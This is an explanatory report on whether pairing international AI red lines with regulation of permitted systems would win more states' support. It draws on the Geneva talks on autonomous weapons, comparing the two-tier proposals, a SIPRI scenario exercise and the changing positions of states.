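# Would pairing AI red lines with regulation of permitted systems win more states?

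## What are prohibitions and a regulated middle tier?

A two-tier agreement prohibits some systems or uses of a technology and sets conditions on the rest. It may appeal to governments that will not sign a full ban. For example, a country's warships might carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could aim. Its government would refuse a treaty against all autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention), because the treaty would ban those guns. But it might sign a treaty that bans machines built to hunt people and sets rules for missile defence.

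Governments have discussed agreements that pair prohibitions with regulation in Geneva for years. Campaigners, meanwhile, have called for international prohibitions on certain AI capabilities and uses, focusing mostly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Would more states accept those prohibitions if they came with licensing or safety rules for the permitted models, or would the pairing weaken the prohibitions?

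### Banned, regulated and free

The prohibited tier of an agreement forbids certain systems, capabilities or uses in all circumstances. The regulated tier permits the remaining systems on conditions such as licensing, testing, human control or reporting. It is also called the middle tier because it sits between what the agreement bans and what it leaves unregulated. *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the approach as a prohibition on certain types and uses of autonomous weapons, plus limits and requirements on the development and use of all the rest.

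Medicines work roughly this way. Pharmacies may not sell some substances to anyone, because regulators have decided that no benefit justifies the danger. A prescription drug reaches patients only through a doctor, and only after its manufacturer has shown in trials that it works and is acceptably safe. Anyone can buy camomile tea at a supermarket. Products can also move between these categories. Ibuprofen began as a prescription drug, and shops now sell it without a prescription.

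The example also shows how a ban differs from a refused licence. A company whose drug fails its trials can reapply with a better drug or better data, but under a ban no evidence of careful use would win approval.

Wording can hide this difference. "Nobody may use an autonomous weapon without human control" reads like a prohibition, and "anyone who uses an autonomous weapon must keep it under human control" reads like regulation, but both forbid the same conduct. The rolling text is the Geneva chair's series of drafts of possible elements of an instrument, and its November 2024 version contains several prohibitions. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, one of them covers weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". That prohibition stops applying to a weapon if its owner adds the control. The number of prohibitions in a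 draft is therefore a poor guide to how much it bans. A better test is whether any system stays forbidden however carefully its owner operates it.

Definitions determine which systems stay free of both the ban and the regulations. In Bruun's version, the regulated tier covers every autonomous weapon that isn't banned, so only systems that don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon stay free, such as a drone whose pilot picks each target by remote control. For AI, a threshold of size or capability could set the boundary, with small models below it and frontier models above.

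### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the main treaty is a framework of general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties add new rules, and the bans and restrictions are in five protocols. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind permanently. Another, on mines, already combines prohibition with regulation. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, and it restricts mines that neither self-destruct nor deactivate themselves to fenced, monitored and marked areas.

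The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every fifth year. According to the United Nations, they also use these meetings to set the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts, which may be to negotiate a new protocol or only to study a problem. The group is open to all parties and has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017.

The parties decide by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), by the UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman, explains that consensus requires only that no state formally objects. This is less demanding than unanimity, since a state can dislike a text and keep quiet, but it still allows a single country to block a proposal (Human Rights Watch, 2021). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November 2026 opposition from major military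 powers, including the United States and Russia, kept the 128 parties from authorising treaty negotiations.

No rule explicitly establishes the veto. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers delegates to Article 8 of the Convention, under which the parties adopt a protocol in the same way they adopted the Convention. They adopted the Convention without a vote because, according to Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another procedure, and Rosert proposed a two-thirds majority as a fallback. The parties have nonetheless kept the tradition of adopting protocols without a vote.

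Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with keeping militarily significant states in the negotiations, including some that doubt the need for any new rules on autonomous weapons, but they also blame it for slow progress. When CCW states could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, and later cluster munitions, willing governments negotiated both bans elsewhere.

The CCW belongs to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed that both rules apply to autonomous weapons. A treaty clause against "inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons" would therefore ban only weapons that are already illegal. Governments disagree about how much this matters. JURIST reported that at the November 2026 conference, Russia contended that existing law already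 governs autonomous technologies, while a majority of the participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

### Red lines, licences and safety obligations

An AI red line is a proposed international prohibition on an AI capability, behaviour or use that supporters of the prohibition consider unacceptable whatever the benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, did much to popularise the phrase. Its organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The IPU, the international organisation of national parliaments, describes the campaign's aim as categorical prohibitions on what an AI system may be built or used to do.

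Some red lines restrict what people do with an AI system, such as handing it nuclear launch decisions, regardless of what else the system can do, while others restrict what developers may build, such as systems that copy themselves without human authorisation. For red lines on behaviour, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, would require developers to show before deployment, with high confidence, that their systems will not cross the line. The post adds that developers probably cannot show this for many current systems based on large language models.

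The two tiers begin to overlap here, because somebody has to check the developer's proof. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* expect national regulators to do this by licensing advanced systems and imposing safety audits. This kind of licensing is a way to enforce a ban. A regulated tier goes further by placing conditions on models that cross no red line.

Under a licensing regime, a company like OpenAI or Anthropic needs permission before it acts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and likens it to drug approval. The developer tests the model extensively, works out who could do harm with it and how, and presents the results to the regulator, which then decides whether the model may go on the market.

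Regulators can also require permission before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual path to this. At first, companies only notify the government of a planned frontier training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a model. As risks rise, regulators start to require a risk assessment. This might be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to make similar arguments. Eventually, companies might need advance approval for particular runs, which regulators would refuse unless they were assured that the risks were low enough.

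Safety obligations impose duties on developers without requiring them to get approval first. INNOQ's *Article 55* reproduces the four that the European Union's AI Act imposes on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. In the United States, two House members proposed similar obligations in July 2026 in the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's requirements as model cards (documents that describe a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal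 Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points to a lighter duty, the periodic private reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require.

Some proposals fall between licensing and reporting duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Like licensing, a power to block gives the government the final decision, but it need not require every developer to apply for permission. The choice matters for a treaty because a licensing tier would commit each government to run an authority that can refuse its own companies permission, whereas a tier of reporting duties might require little more than an office to receive the reports.

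### Four meanings of "support"

Accounts of disarmament talks often give a number of supporting states, and the number can stand for quite different things.

The weakest kind of support is endorsement of the structure. A government accepts that an agreement should ban some systems and regulate others, but leaves open whether it should be binding. Bruun was referring to this kind of support when describing growing support among states for a two-tiered approach as one possible way forward.

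A state can favour a binding treaty without favouring a regulated middle tier. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states at the November 2026 conference that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. The total combines both groups, although openness to negotiating is a much weaker commitment than support. It also doesn't show which structure each state prefers, since it could include states that want a plain ban with no middle tier.

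Accepting a text means voting for it or, under consensus, not objecting to it. Ebo and Prizeman show that such acceptance can mean little. States can join a consensus while recording reservations, or "dissociate" themselves from particular paragraphs, as the United States did in July 2025 with four parts of a UN report on information security. Opposition can also look smaller than it is, because when one delegation blocks a decision, other governments that share its view can stay silent. Taking part in negotiations does not prove that a state will accept the result either. The Netherlands took part in the talks on the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, then cast the only vote against it.

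A state becomes legally bound by a treaty by ratifying it, or by acceding to it if the state joins later. Many governments do not take this step. The CCW's parties adopted each of its protocols by consensus, but some have not joined them all. Of the 128 parties listed in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, 117 have joined the protocol on incendiary weapons, 111 the one on blinding lasers, 107 the amended one on mines, and only 99 the one on explosive remnants of war.

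These meanings can't be ranked from weaker to stronger support, because a government can endorse two tiers and oppose a treaty, or want a treaty and oppose two tiers. A claim that a middle tier "won over" a state therefore needs to specify what the state did.

### Dilution and coverage

Dilution is a loss of content in a rule during negotiation. It takes four forms, and a text can suffer several at once.

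Negotiators can narrow a rule to cover fewer things. In 2011, the CCW parties considered a draft protocol on cluster munitions whose ban would have applied mostly to munitions more than thirty years old. Moving a system from the prohibited tier to the regulated tier also narrows the ban, even though the system is still subject to rules.

Exceptions can weaken a red line. If a red line against AI systems that attack power grids exempted national security agencies, it would keep its full scope on paper but lose most of its effect on the actors best able to mount such attacks.

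A rule can end up only restating existing law. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a version from the November 2026 drafting in which the new instrument would primarily "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

Finally, they can weaken a rule's legal force without changing what it covers, for example by replacing "shall" with "should" or a treaty with a declaration. Løvold reports that the proposed "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" in a single night.

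A change dilutes a ban only if it makes the ban weaker than it was in an earlier proposal or draft. Many changes are harmless. For example, negotiators can add licensing rules for permitted models without changing the ban.

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that takes place under the jurisdiction of states that have joined. It can differ greatly from what a count of those states would suggest. The nuclear ban treaty passed in 2017 with 122 votes in favour, Ebo and Prizeman record, and no nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations. Even if all 122 states had ratified it the next day, the treaty would have covered none of the nuclear-weapon states' warheads. To take invented figures for AI, suppose two countries hosted 90 per cent of frontier development. A treaty joined by every other country would cover 10 per cent of that development, while a treaty joined by only those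 two would cover 90 per cent.

The relevant activity depends on the rule. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that broad endorsement can sustain some humanitarian norms, whereas rules on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. AI red lines differ in a similar way. Any government could use AI for mass surveillance, so each new party to a ban on that use adds some coverage. A ban on training a certain kind of frontier model gains coverage only from states where companies have the chips and staff to train one.

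## Which two-tier proposals did states put forward in Geneva?

Campaigners first asked for a ban with no second tier. In 2008 Landmine Action, a British charity, called for a treaty to stop robots from using lethal force autonomously, and in September 2009 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control called for a ban on developing or using armed autonomous systems. *French Defense Ethics Committee's Opinion*, a commentary on the French position, recounts both appeals. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, the year governments took up the subject under the CCW. They wanted a ban before armies had the weapons. In *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Human Rights Watch argued that every country has a duty to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

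Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, recorded in 2017 that Australia, South Korea and the United States called a prohibition premature. Belgium, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland supported a political declaration. Cuba wanted an instrument that would prohibit autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Cuba's proposal had two tiers in outline, but it conceded very little to opponents of a ban because every autonomous weapon would still have been illegal. The later proposals leave some autonomous weapons in the permitted tier.

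### The Red Cross position of May 2021

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, published a two-tier position in May 2021. It starts from how autonomous weapons find their targets. According to a paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the ICRC says the weapons' sensors respond to anything that matches a general "target profile", so the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The ICRC warns, for example, that a civilian bus could set off a weapon programmed to recognise military vehicles.

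The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot reasonably anticipate and weapons that target people. It would regulate the rest. The conditions Bruun reports include limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places where no civilians are present. They also include strict limits on time and area for weapons that nobody can supervise or switch off after launch, if armies used them at all.

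The ban on targeting people goes well beyond existing law, which allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, traces such proposals to ethical and human rights concerns and notes that Argentina and Palestine also supported a ban on anti-personnel systems. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) was still calling for binding rules with both prohibitions and restrictions.

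### The French and German papers

The earliest state papers with a two-tier structure date from the summer of 2021. France took its version from its independent Defence Ethics Committee, whose *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) distinguished weapons that can change their own rules of operation from "partially autonomous" weapons that remain under human control. According to FCAS Forum, which focuses on a planned European combat aircraft, a first joint Franco-German paper dates from June. In August, France submitted its own *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), and Chile and Mexico introduced elements for a binding instrument, also with prohibitions and regulations.

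France proposed that states renounce "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, meaning weapons that act without any human supervision or chain of command by setting their own objectives or changing their mission without human approval. States would regulate "partially" autonomous weapons through national measures such as legal reviews, testing and training. These weapons can identify and engage targets by themselves as long as a commander has defined the mission, so they are already autonomous weapons under the usual definition.

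The French ban is therefore very narrow. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, called narrowness the most important feature of the committee's definition. A weapon that rewrites its own orders seems to have little military use, whereas France expected "important operational benefits" from partially autonomous weapons. Bruun observes that the CCW's existing outright bans also mostly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest.

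France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) followed in September. It kept the same division and spelled out the duties for permitted weapons, including certification, investigation of alleged violations, and limits on where and for how long the weapons operate. It also proposed a committee of technical experts to track the technology. Five more governments joined them the next year, when Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) urged the Group of Governmental Experts to seek consensus on a "two-tier approach". Under this approach, states would outlaw lethal weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features.

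Several of these governments had previously declined to pursue a ban treaty. The Netherlands and Spain were among those supporting a political declaration in 2017. In March 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) pressed Germany to turn its statements about the need to prohibit killer robots into treaty negotiations. That September, France and Germany endorsed a declaration at the United Nations, and Human Rights Watch again urged them to negotiate a ban. In a separate release about a poll in ten European countries, including Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, Human Rights Watch noted that none of the ten governments was working for new international law on these weapons.

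It's less clear that the 2022 paper reversed that position. The paper describes weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law as already "de facto prohibited", refers to commitments that states would implement nationally, and does not call for a treaty. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, nevertheless count it among the proposals that called for new law.

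China also submitted a two-tier proposal in 2022, which would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. According to Anand and Puscas, China justified the split by arguing that a general prohibition could undermine states' legitimate defence and even their peaceful use of the technology. Like France, China used the regulated tier to protect weapons from the ban.

### Two rival drafts

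By March 2023, the governments that had called a ban premature had also sponsored a text containing prohibitions. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). According to UNODA, Poland joined them in a later revision, bringing the number of sponsors to seven.

Eleven states submitted a rival text, a draft treaty titled *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), to the CCW in August 2022: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Colombia, Palestine and Peru joined them as sponsors of the May 2023 version. The Philippine Permanent Mission in Geneva said that the 2022 draft showed its commitment to preventing machines from taking life-or-death decisions or "reducing humans to mere data sets".

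The table sets the March 2023 text of the draft articles beside the August 2022 text of the protocol.

| | Draft articles | Draft Protocol VI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Creates no new legal obligation | Binds the states that join and requires them to suppress violations |
| Prohibited weapons | Weapons incapable of lawful use, including any designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to operate outside commanders' responsibility | Weapons designed to attack outside meaningful human control, and whose use violates humanitarian law or "the dictates of public conscience" |
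| Prohibited acts | Design, development and use | Development, production, possession, acquisition, deployment, transfer and use |
| Human control of permitted weapons | A responsible chain of human command; monitoring is one possible precaution | Meaningful human control throughout the weapon's life, including the ability to abort its operation |
| Development of permitted weapons | Rigorous testing, legal reviews, and consideration of limits on targets, duration and area | Legal reviews, risk assessments, security against hacking, and no data that could perpetuate social bias |
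| Use of permitted weapons | Good faith, due diligence, adequate reliability and feasible precautions | Human control as above, and no lasting environmental damage |
| Accountability | National training, incident reports and investigations | Registration and tracking of weapons, annual reports and an annual conference of parties |

Both texts prohibit some weapons and regulate others. The draft articles take their prohibitions from existing humanitarian law, and Article 7 states that the articles do not create legal obligations or authorise departures from them. So a government could accept all the draft articles without giving up any weapon it can lawfully use now.

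Humanitarian law requires "feasible precautions" in attack, and governments disagree about what this means for a weapon that chooses its own target. The draft articles do offer possible answers, such as warning civilians or changing the time of an attack. The United States has defended the draft by arguing that states should spell out how existing rules apply. The articles also treat autonomy as a possible safeguard. Commanders "may need to consider" using an autonomous weapon when it would put civilians at less risk than the alternatives.

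The protocol's definition of meaningful human control would add a requirement that operators be able to supervise a weapon effectively and to deactivate it or abort its operation. A highly accurate weapon without those controls could fall under the ban even if its owner planned to use it only against tanks in an empty desert. The draft articles would leave that weapon in the regulated tier.

The protocol's wording may weaken this prohibition because an "and" connects the clause on human control with the clause on humanitarian law and public conscience. Read literally, the protocol bans a weapon only if it fails both tests, so the tank-hunting weapon would not be banned unless its use also violated humanitarian law or offended public conscience. Anand and Puscas treat the loss of human control as sufficient ground for prohibition, which is presumably what the sponsors intended. According to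 Bruun, the 2023 version also addressed responsibility by prohibiting weapons whose use "cannot be traced".

According to Boulanin, the United States and its co-sponsors had already acknowledged in 2022 that their proposals were compatible with a two-tier approach. They objected to deciding on a binding treaty before agreeing on its content because, as the head of the US delegation repeatedly put it, "form should follow function". The governments behind the draft protocol thought the CCW existed to write binding rules.

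Austria, Palestine and Pakistan also wanted new law. In March 2023 they submitted papers calling for prohibitions on weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). In May the expert group adopted a report that the ICRC (2023) described as a structure of "non-binding prohibitions and limitations". In November the CCW parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch). *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* called this mandate weak and unambitious. The mandate postponed the dispute over legal form, and the chair began the rolling text under it in 2024.

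### Four ways to divide the tiers

By then "two tiers" meant several things. Bruun's SIPRI report of August 2024 lists four of the structures that states had proposed:

- The first tier contains prohibitions and limits, and the second contains positive requirements, such as training.
- The first tier governs development, and the second governs use.
- The first tier contains prohibitions, and the second contains limits and requirements for everything else.
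- The first tier bans "fully" autonomous weapons, and the second regulates "partially" autonomous ones.

Two governments that endorse "a two-tier approach" may have agreed on very little, because the proposals divide the tiers differently. For example, a rule against using autonomous weapons in towns belongs in the first tier if that tier contains all the "must nots", but in the second if the first is reserved for outright prohibitions. If one tier covers development and the other covers use, the rule goes in the tier on use. That division doesn't guarantee that anything is banned, since both tiers could consist of conditions. Under the French structure, the rule could apply only to partially autonomous weapons, because fully autonomous ones are already banned.

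SIPRI adopted the division between prohibitions and everything else, and tested what might go in each tier with a scenario exercise in Stockholm on 22 and 23 January 2024. The Swedish, Dutch and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the project. Bruun thanks 22 experts for taking part, including military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, academics, and people from civil society and the ICRC. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what was said but not who said it.

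SIPRI made up two loitering munitions, drones that circle an area searching for a target to attack. The Alpha-100 could search for tanks for up to two hours, and the Beta-100 could search for enemy soldiers for up to 20 minutes. Both operated without a radio link, so nobody could call them back. SIPRI then varied the targets, software and surroundings. For each weapon, participants first held a mock weapons review to look for features or uses that should be off limits in all circumstances. They then discussed which controls they would want in specific operations.

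Most participants tolerated the use of the Alpha-100 against tanks in an area free of civilians. A tank remains a lawful target for two hours, so a commander can judge its status in advance. More than half wanted a categorical ban on its use against fighters' pick-up trucks, since a truck can return to civilian use after the weapon is launched. Everyone rejected a version of the Beta-100 that would attack civilians it classified as taking part in the fighting, based on whether they carried a weapon and stood in an "offensive posture".

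Participants were evenly divided over the original Beta-100, which was aimed at soldiers in trenches. Opponents argued that software cannot reliably recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects, and some objected on principle to reducing a person to data points. Supporters replied that the law allows some delay between the commander's judgement and the strike, and that strict limits on time and area could make the delay acceptable.

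Machine learning also divided the participants. SIPRI replaced the Alpha-100's hand-written recognition rules with software trained on data, which raised its accuracy from 85 to 95 per cent but made its behaviour harder to predict. About half said this alone was reason to prohibit the weapon, despite the better accuracy. The rest thought tighter limits on its use could compensate. Nearly everyone agreed on banning weapons that keep learning to recognise targets after activation.

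The participants agreed more on requirements for permitted weapons. They agreed that users need extensive information about the area and need to know how the weapon performs and fails, and that everyone from programmer to commander needs a clearly defined role. Bruun concludes that there may be more room for agreement on the second tier, partly because many participants saw few, if any, technical features as inherently unlawful.

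The exercise is better evidence of where lawyers agree than of what governments would sign. Most participants specialised in humanitarian law, and Bruun acknowledges that this probably made ethical arguments less prominent. Even so, the results suggest a difficulty for the two-tier approach, because experts can agree that a prohibited tier should exist and still find little to put in it that existing law does not already forbid.

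### One weapon under the different proposals

The Beta-100 illustrates how the proposals differ. Suppose a commander sends it over a trench line with no civilians nearby, and enemy jamming prevents any contact with it after launch. The system recognises soldiers with 85 per cent accuracy.

The ICRC's position would bar armies from using an autonomous weapon that targets people, even if it had better software or a smaller search area.

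Under the French and Franco-German papers, the weapon would probably be legal. The commander has chosen the area, the time limit and the type of target, and the Beta-100 cannot change them, so it is only partially autonomous. It would still need a legal review, testing and appropriate human control. The seven-state paper of 2022 lists communication links and the ability to deactivate the weapon among its control measures, but adds "unless technically not feasible". A government could argue that jamming makes these measures infeasible. France (2024) still defended the distinction between full and partial autonomy.

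The draft articles would also put the Beta-100 in the regulated tier, because its designers did not build it to attack civilians and its commander remains responsible. The deciding factor would be whether it performs with "adequate reliability" in the circumstances. The articles set no figure for this, and each government would judge it for itself. Many of the experts in Stockholm thought 85 per cent was too low for any use, while others would have accepted it for some targets and places.

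Under the August 2022 draft of Protocol VI, the Beta-100 fails the test of human control because nobody can abort the attack. If the ban also requires a violation of humanitarian law or public conscience, the Beta-100's legality may depend on whether it can tell a fighting soldier from a surrendering one, a distinction the draft specifically mentions. The Beta-100 could move into the regulated tier if it had a jam-resistant link and an operator had the time and information to stop each strike, but the ICRC would still ban it.

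## Did the second tier win over states that had rejected a ban?

The second tier probably won over some states that had rejected a ban. Several European governments that had declined to negotiate a treaty now support negotiations, and the United States and some of its allies accepted a two-tier structure while still refusing a treaty. But these governments account for a small part of the rise in recorded support. Most of the states in the later totals had never rejected a ban, and many had never stated a position.

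### Thirty states for a ban

*Country Views on Killer Robots* (Stop Killer Robots, 2020) lists thirty states that were calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by March 2020. Pakistan was the first, in May 2013. Ten states joined in 2016 but only two in 2019, so fewer new states were joining the call even before the European two-tier papers appeared in 2021. Austria was the only European Union member on the list. China was included with the qualification that it wanted to ban the use of these weapons but not their development or production.

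The coalition also named eight states as firmly opposed to a treaty: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most other governments had avoided the question or said nothing. In August 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 97 countries that had explained their views in a multilateral forum, about half the world's countries. Of the CCW's parties, 20 had never attended the talks on autonomous weapons, and another 20 had attended without making a statement.

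The list of thirty also understates how many governments could already be said to favour binding rules. In March 2018 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 125 mostly developing countries, asked for a binding instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations" on these weapons. The bloc had therefore requested both tiers three years before France and Germany did, and many of its members also wanted a plain ban.

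### What the later totals measure

Most of the later totals come from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. Its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises governments' replies to the UN Secretary-General's request for views, which followed a General Assembly vote in December 2023. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) follows governments' positions on the chair's rolling text. The General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted on another resolution on 29 October 2026. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports the result.

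| When | Total | What the states or submissions supported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 states | A General Assembly resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect views |
| August 2024 | 47 of 58 submissions | Some prohibitions, some regulations, or both |
| August 2024 | 35 of 58 submissions | Negotiating a binding instrument |
| September 2026 | 130 states | A binding instrument, in general terms |
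| September 2026 | 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties | Negotiating an instrument on the basis of the chair's text |
| October 2026 | 163 states, with 5 against and 9 abstaining | A First Committee resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |
| November 2026 | 98 states | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |

The 2024 figures count submissions, and individual states sent only 49 of the 58, although the overview at one point attributes all 58 to them. The other nine came from bodies such as the European Union and CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, or recorded the outcome of a conference. Depending on how many of those nine took each position, between 38 and 47 individual states supported prohibitions or regulations, and between 26 and 35 supported a binding instrument. The count for prohibitions or regulations also includes any government that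 wanted only one of the tiers. Twelve submissions mentioned the need to prohibit weapons that target people, the most demanding part of the Red Cross position.

The cumulative total of 130 includes every state that has expressed general support for a binding instrument since the monitoring began, whatever that state wants the instrument to contain.

The 76 states made a more specific commitment by agreeing to negotiate on a particular text, but that text left its own legal status open, and some of the 76 have never explicitly supported a legal instrument. The group numbered 46 at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the African parties to the CCW made a joint statement, and four more joined in the expert group's final session. African states had already recommended negotiating a treaty in April 2018, so their joining is weak evidence that the rolling text changed anyone's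 mind. All 76 were responding to drafts from before the last week of talks, when the text changed considerably.

The 70 CCW parties among them make up 55 per cent of the Convention's members. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), that is enough to convene a negotiating conference under Article 8, which requires a majority of the parties.

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty, so it has an interest in high totals, and other organisations often repeat its figures without checking them. Human Rights Watch (2026), which helped found the coalition, credits it with the count of 70 parties, and Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, also attributes the 130 to it. Still, press reports from the November conference roughly match the count of 98 in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A Reuters story in The Express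 Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number at around 100, and the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), put it at more than 100.

### Eight governments over time

Totals don't show how individual governments' positions changed. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) confidentially interviewed officials from every UN regional group. They concluded that governments weigh many considerations they rarely mention in the talks, so the debate can wrongly appear to be only about whether to negotiate a binding treaty.

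France changed its mind about both the structure of an agreement and its legal force. In April 2019 its defence minister, Florence Parly, rejected calls for a ban but said France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine beyond human control. France had told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that it did not intend to acquire robotic weapons that could fire independently. So it was resisting a ban on weapons it said it did not want, which suggests it was worried about how far a ban would reach, or about the treaty itself. The French two-tier paper of 2021 limited the ban's reach by keeping "partially" autonomous weapons legal.

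France took five more years to join a call for treaty negotiations. On 22 October 2026, it was among 50 states that asked the CCW for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting.

Germany was already closer to supporting a ban. By 2020 two successive coalition agreements had committed its governments to work towards a ban on weapons that lack human control, and its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for one in September 2018. But German officials refused to support treaty negotiations, and with France they proposed a non-binding political declaration. Germany also joined the call of October 2026, so its main change was on whether the rules should be legally binding.

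The United Kingdom and the United States accepted the two-tier structure but not a treaty. Both firmly opposed a treaty in 2020, and both sponsored the 2023 draft articles, which have two tiers but no legal force. The UK did not join the 50 states in October 2026, and the United States voted against the First Committee resolution a week later. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law.

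Australia, which also opposed a treaty in 2020 and sponsored the draft articles, explained its reasons more fully. It told the Secretary-General in 2024 that states should first agree on how existing law applies to these weapons, and that humanitarian law does not expressly require human control. A regulated tier can reassure governments that fear losing useful weapons, but it does little for those that consider existing law sufficient, because they see no need for either tier in a new treaty.

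China does not count as a state won over by the second tier, because it had already endorsed a ban of sorts. In 2018 it wanted to outlaw the use of fully autonomous weapons. Its two-tier proposal of 2022 narrowed the ban to "unacceptable" weapons. In 2024 it cited the protocol on blinding lasers as the model for that ban and also asked for a legal instrument on "acceptable" weapons. China changed its position on how the rules should be structured, but it still wanted them to have legal force.

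India has not clearly moved on either question. In 2014 it warned that the idea of meaningful human control could legitimise autonomous weapons, an objection that applies directly to a regulated tier. In March 2019 it said that responsibility for developing and deploying these weapons "should rest with the concerned state", though it also wanted stronger international regulation against their spread. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had asked for a binding instrument a year earlier, so a bloc's statement is a poor guide to what each member would sign.

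Russia has not changed its position. In 2018 it called the whole issue "extremely premature and speculative", according to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. At the November 2026 conference, according to Løvold, it reportedly objected even to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", and so to the two-tier formula.

Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban and has wanted binding rules throughout, so the second tier could not have won it over. Pakistan told the November conference that the decision before it "makes or breaks the credibility" of the Convention.

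Some of the clearest shifts toward supporting new law came from smaller European states. Belgium and Ireland were on Human Rights Watch's 2019 list of ten governments not working for new law. In October 2026 they joined Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year, a plan described in Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Norway, also on the 2019 list, asked that month for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Italy had shown interest in the Franco-German political declaration in 2018, and in 2026 it was among the 50 states asking for a negotiating mandate.

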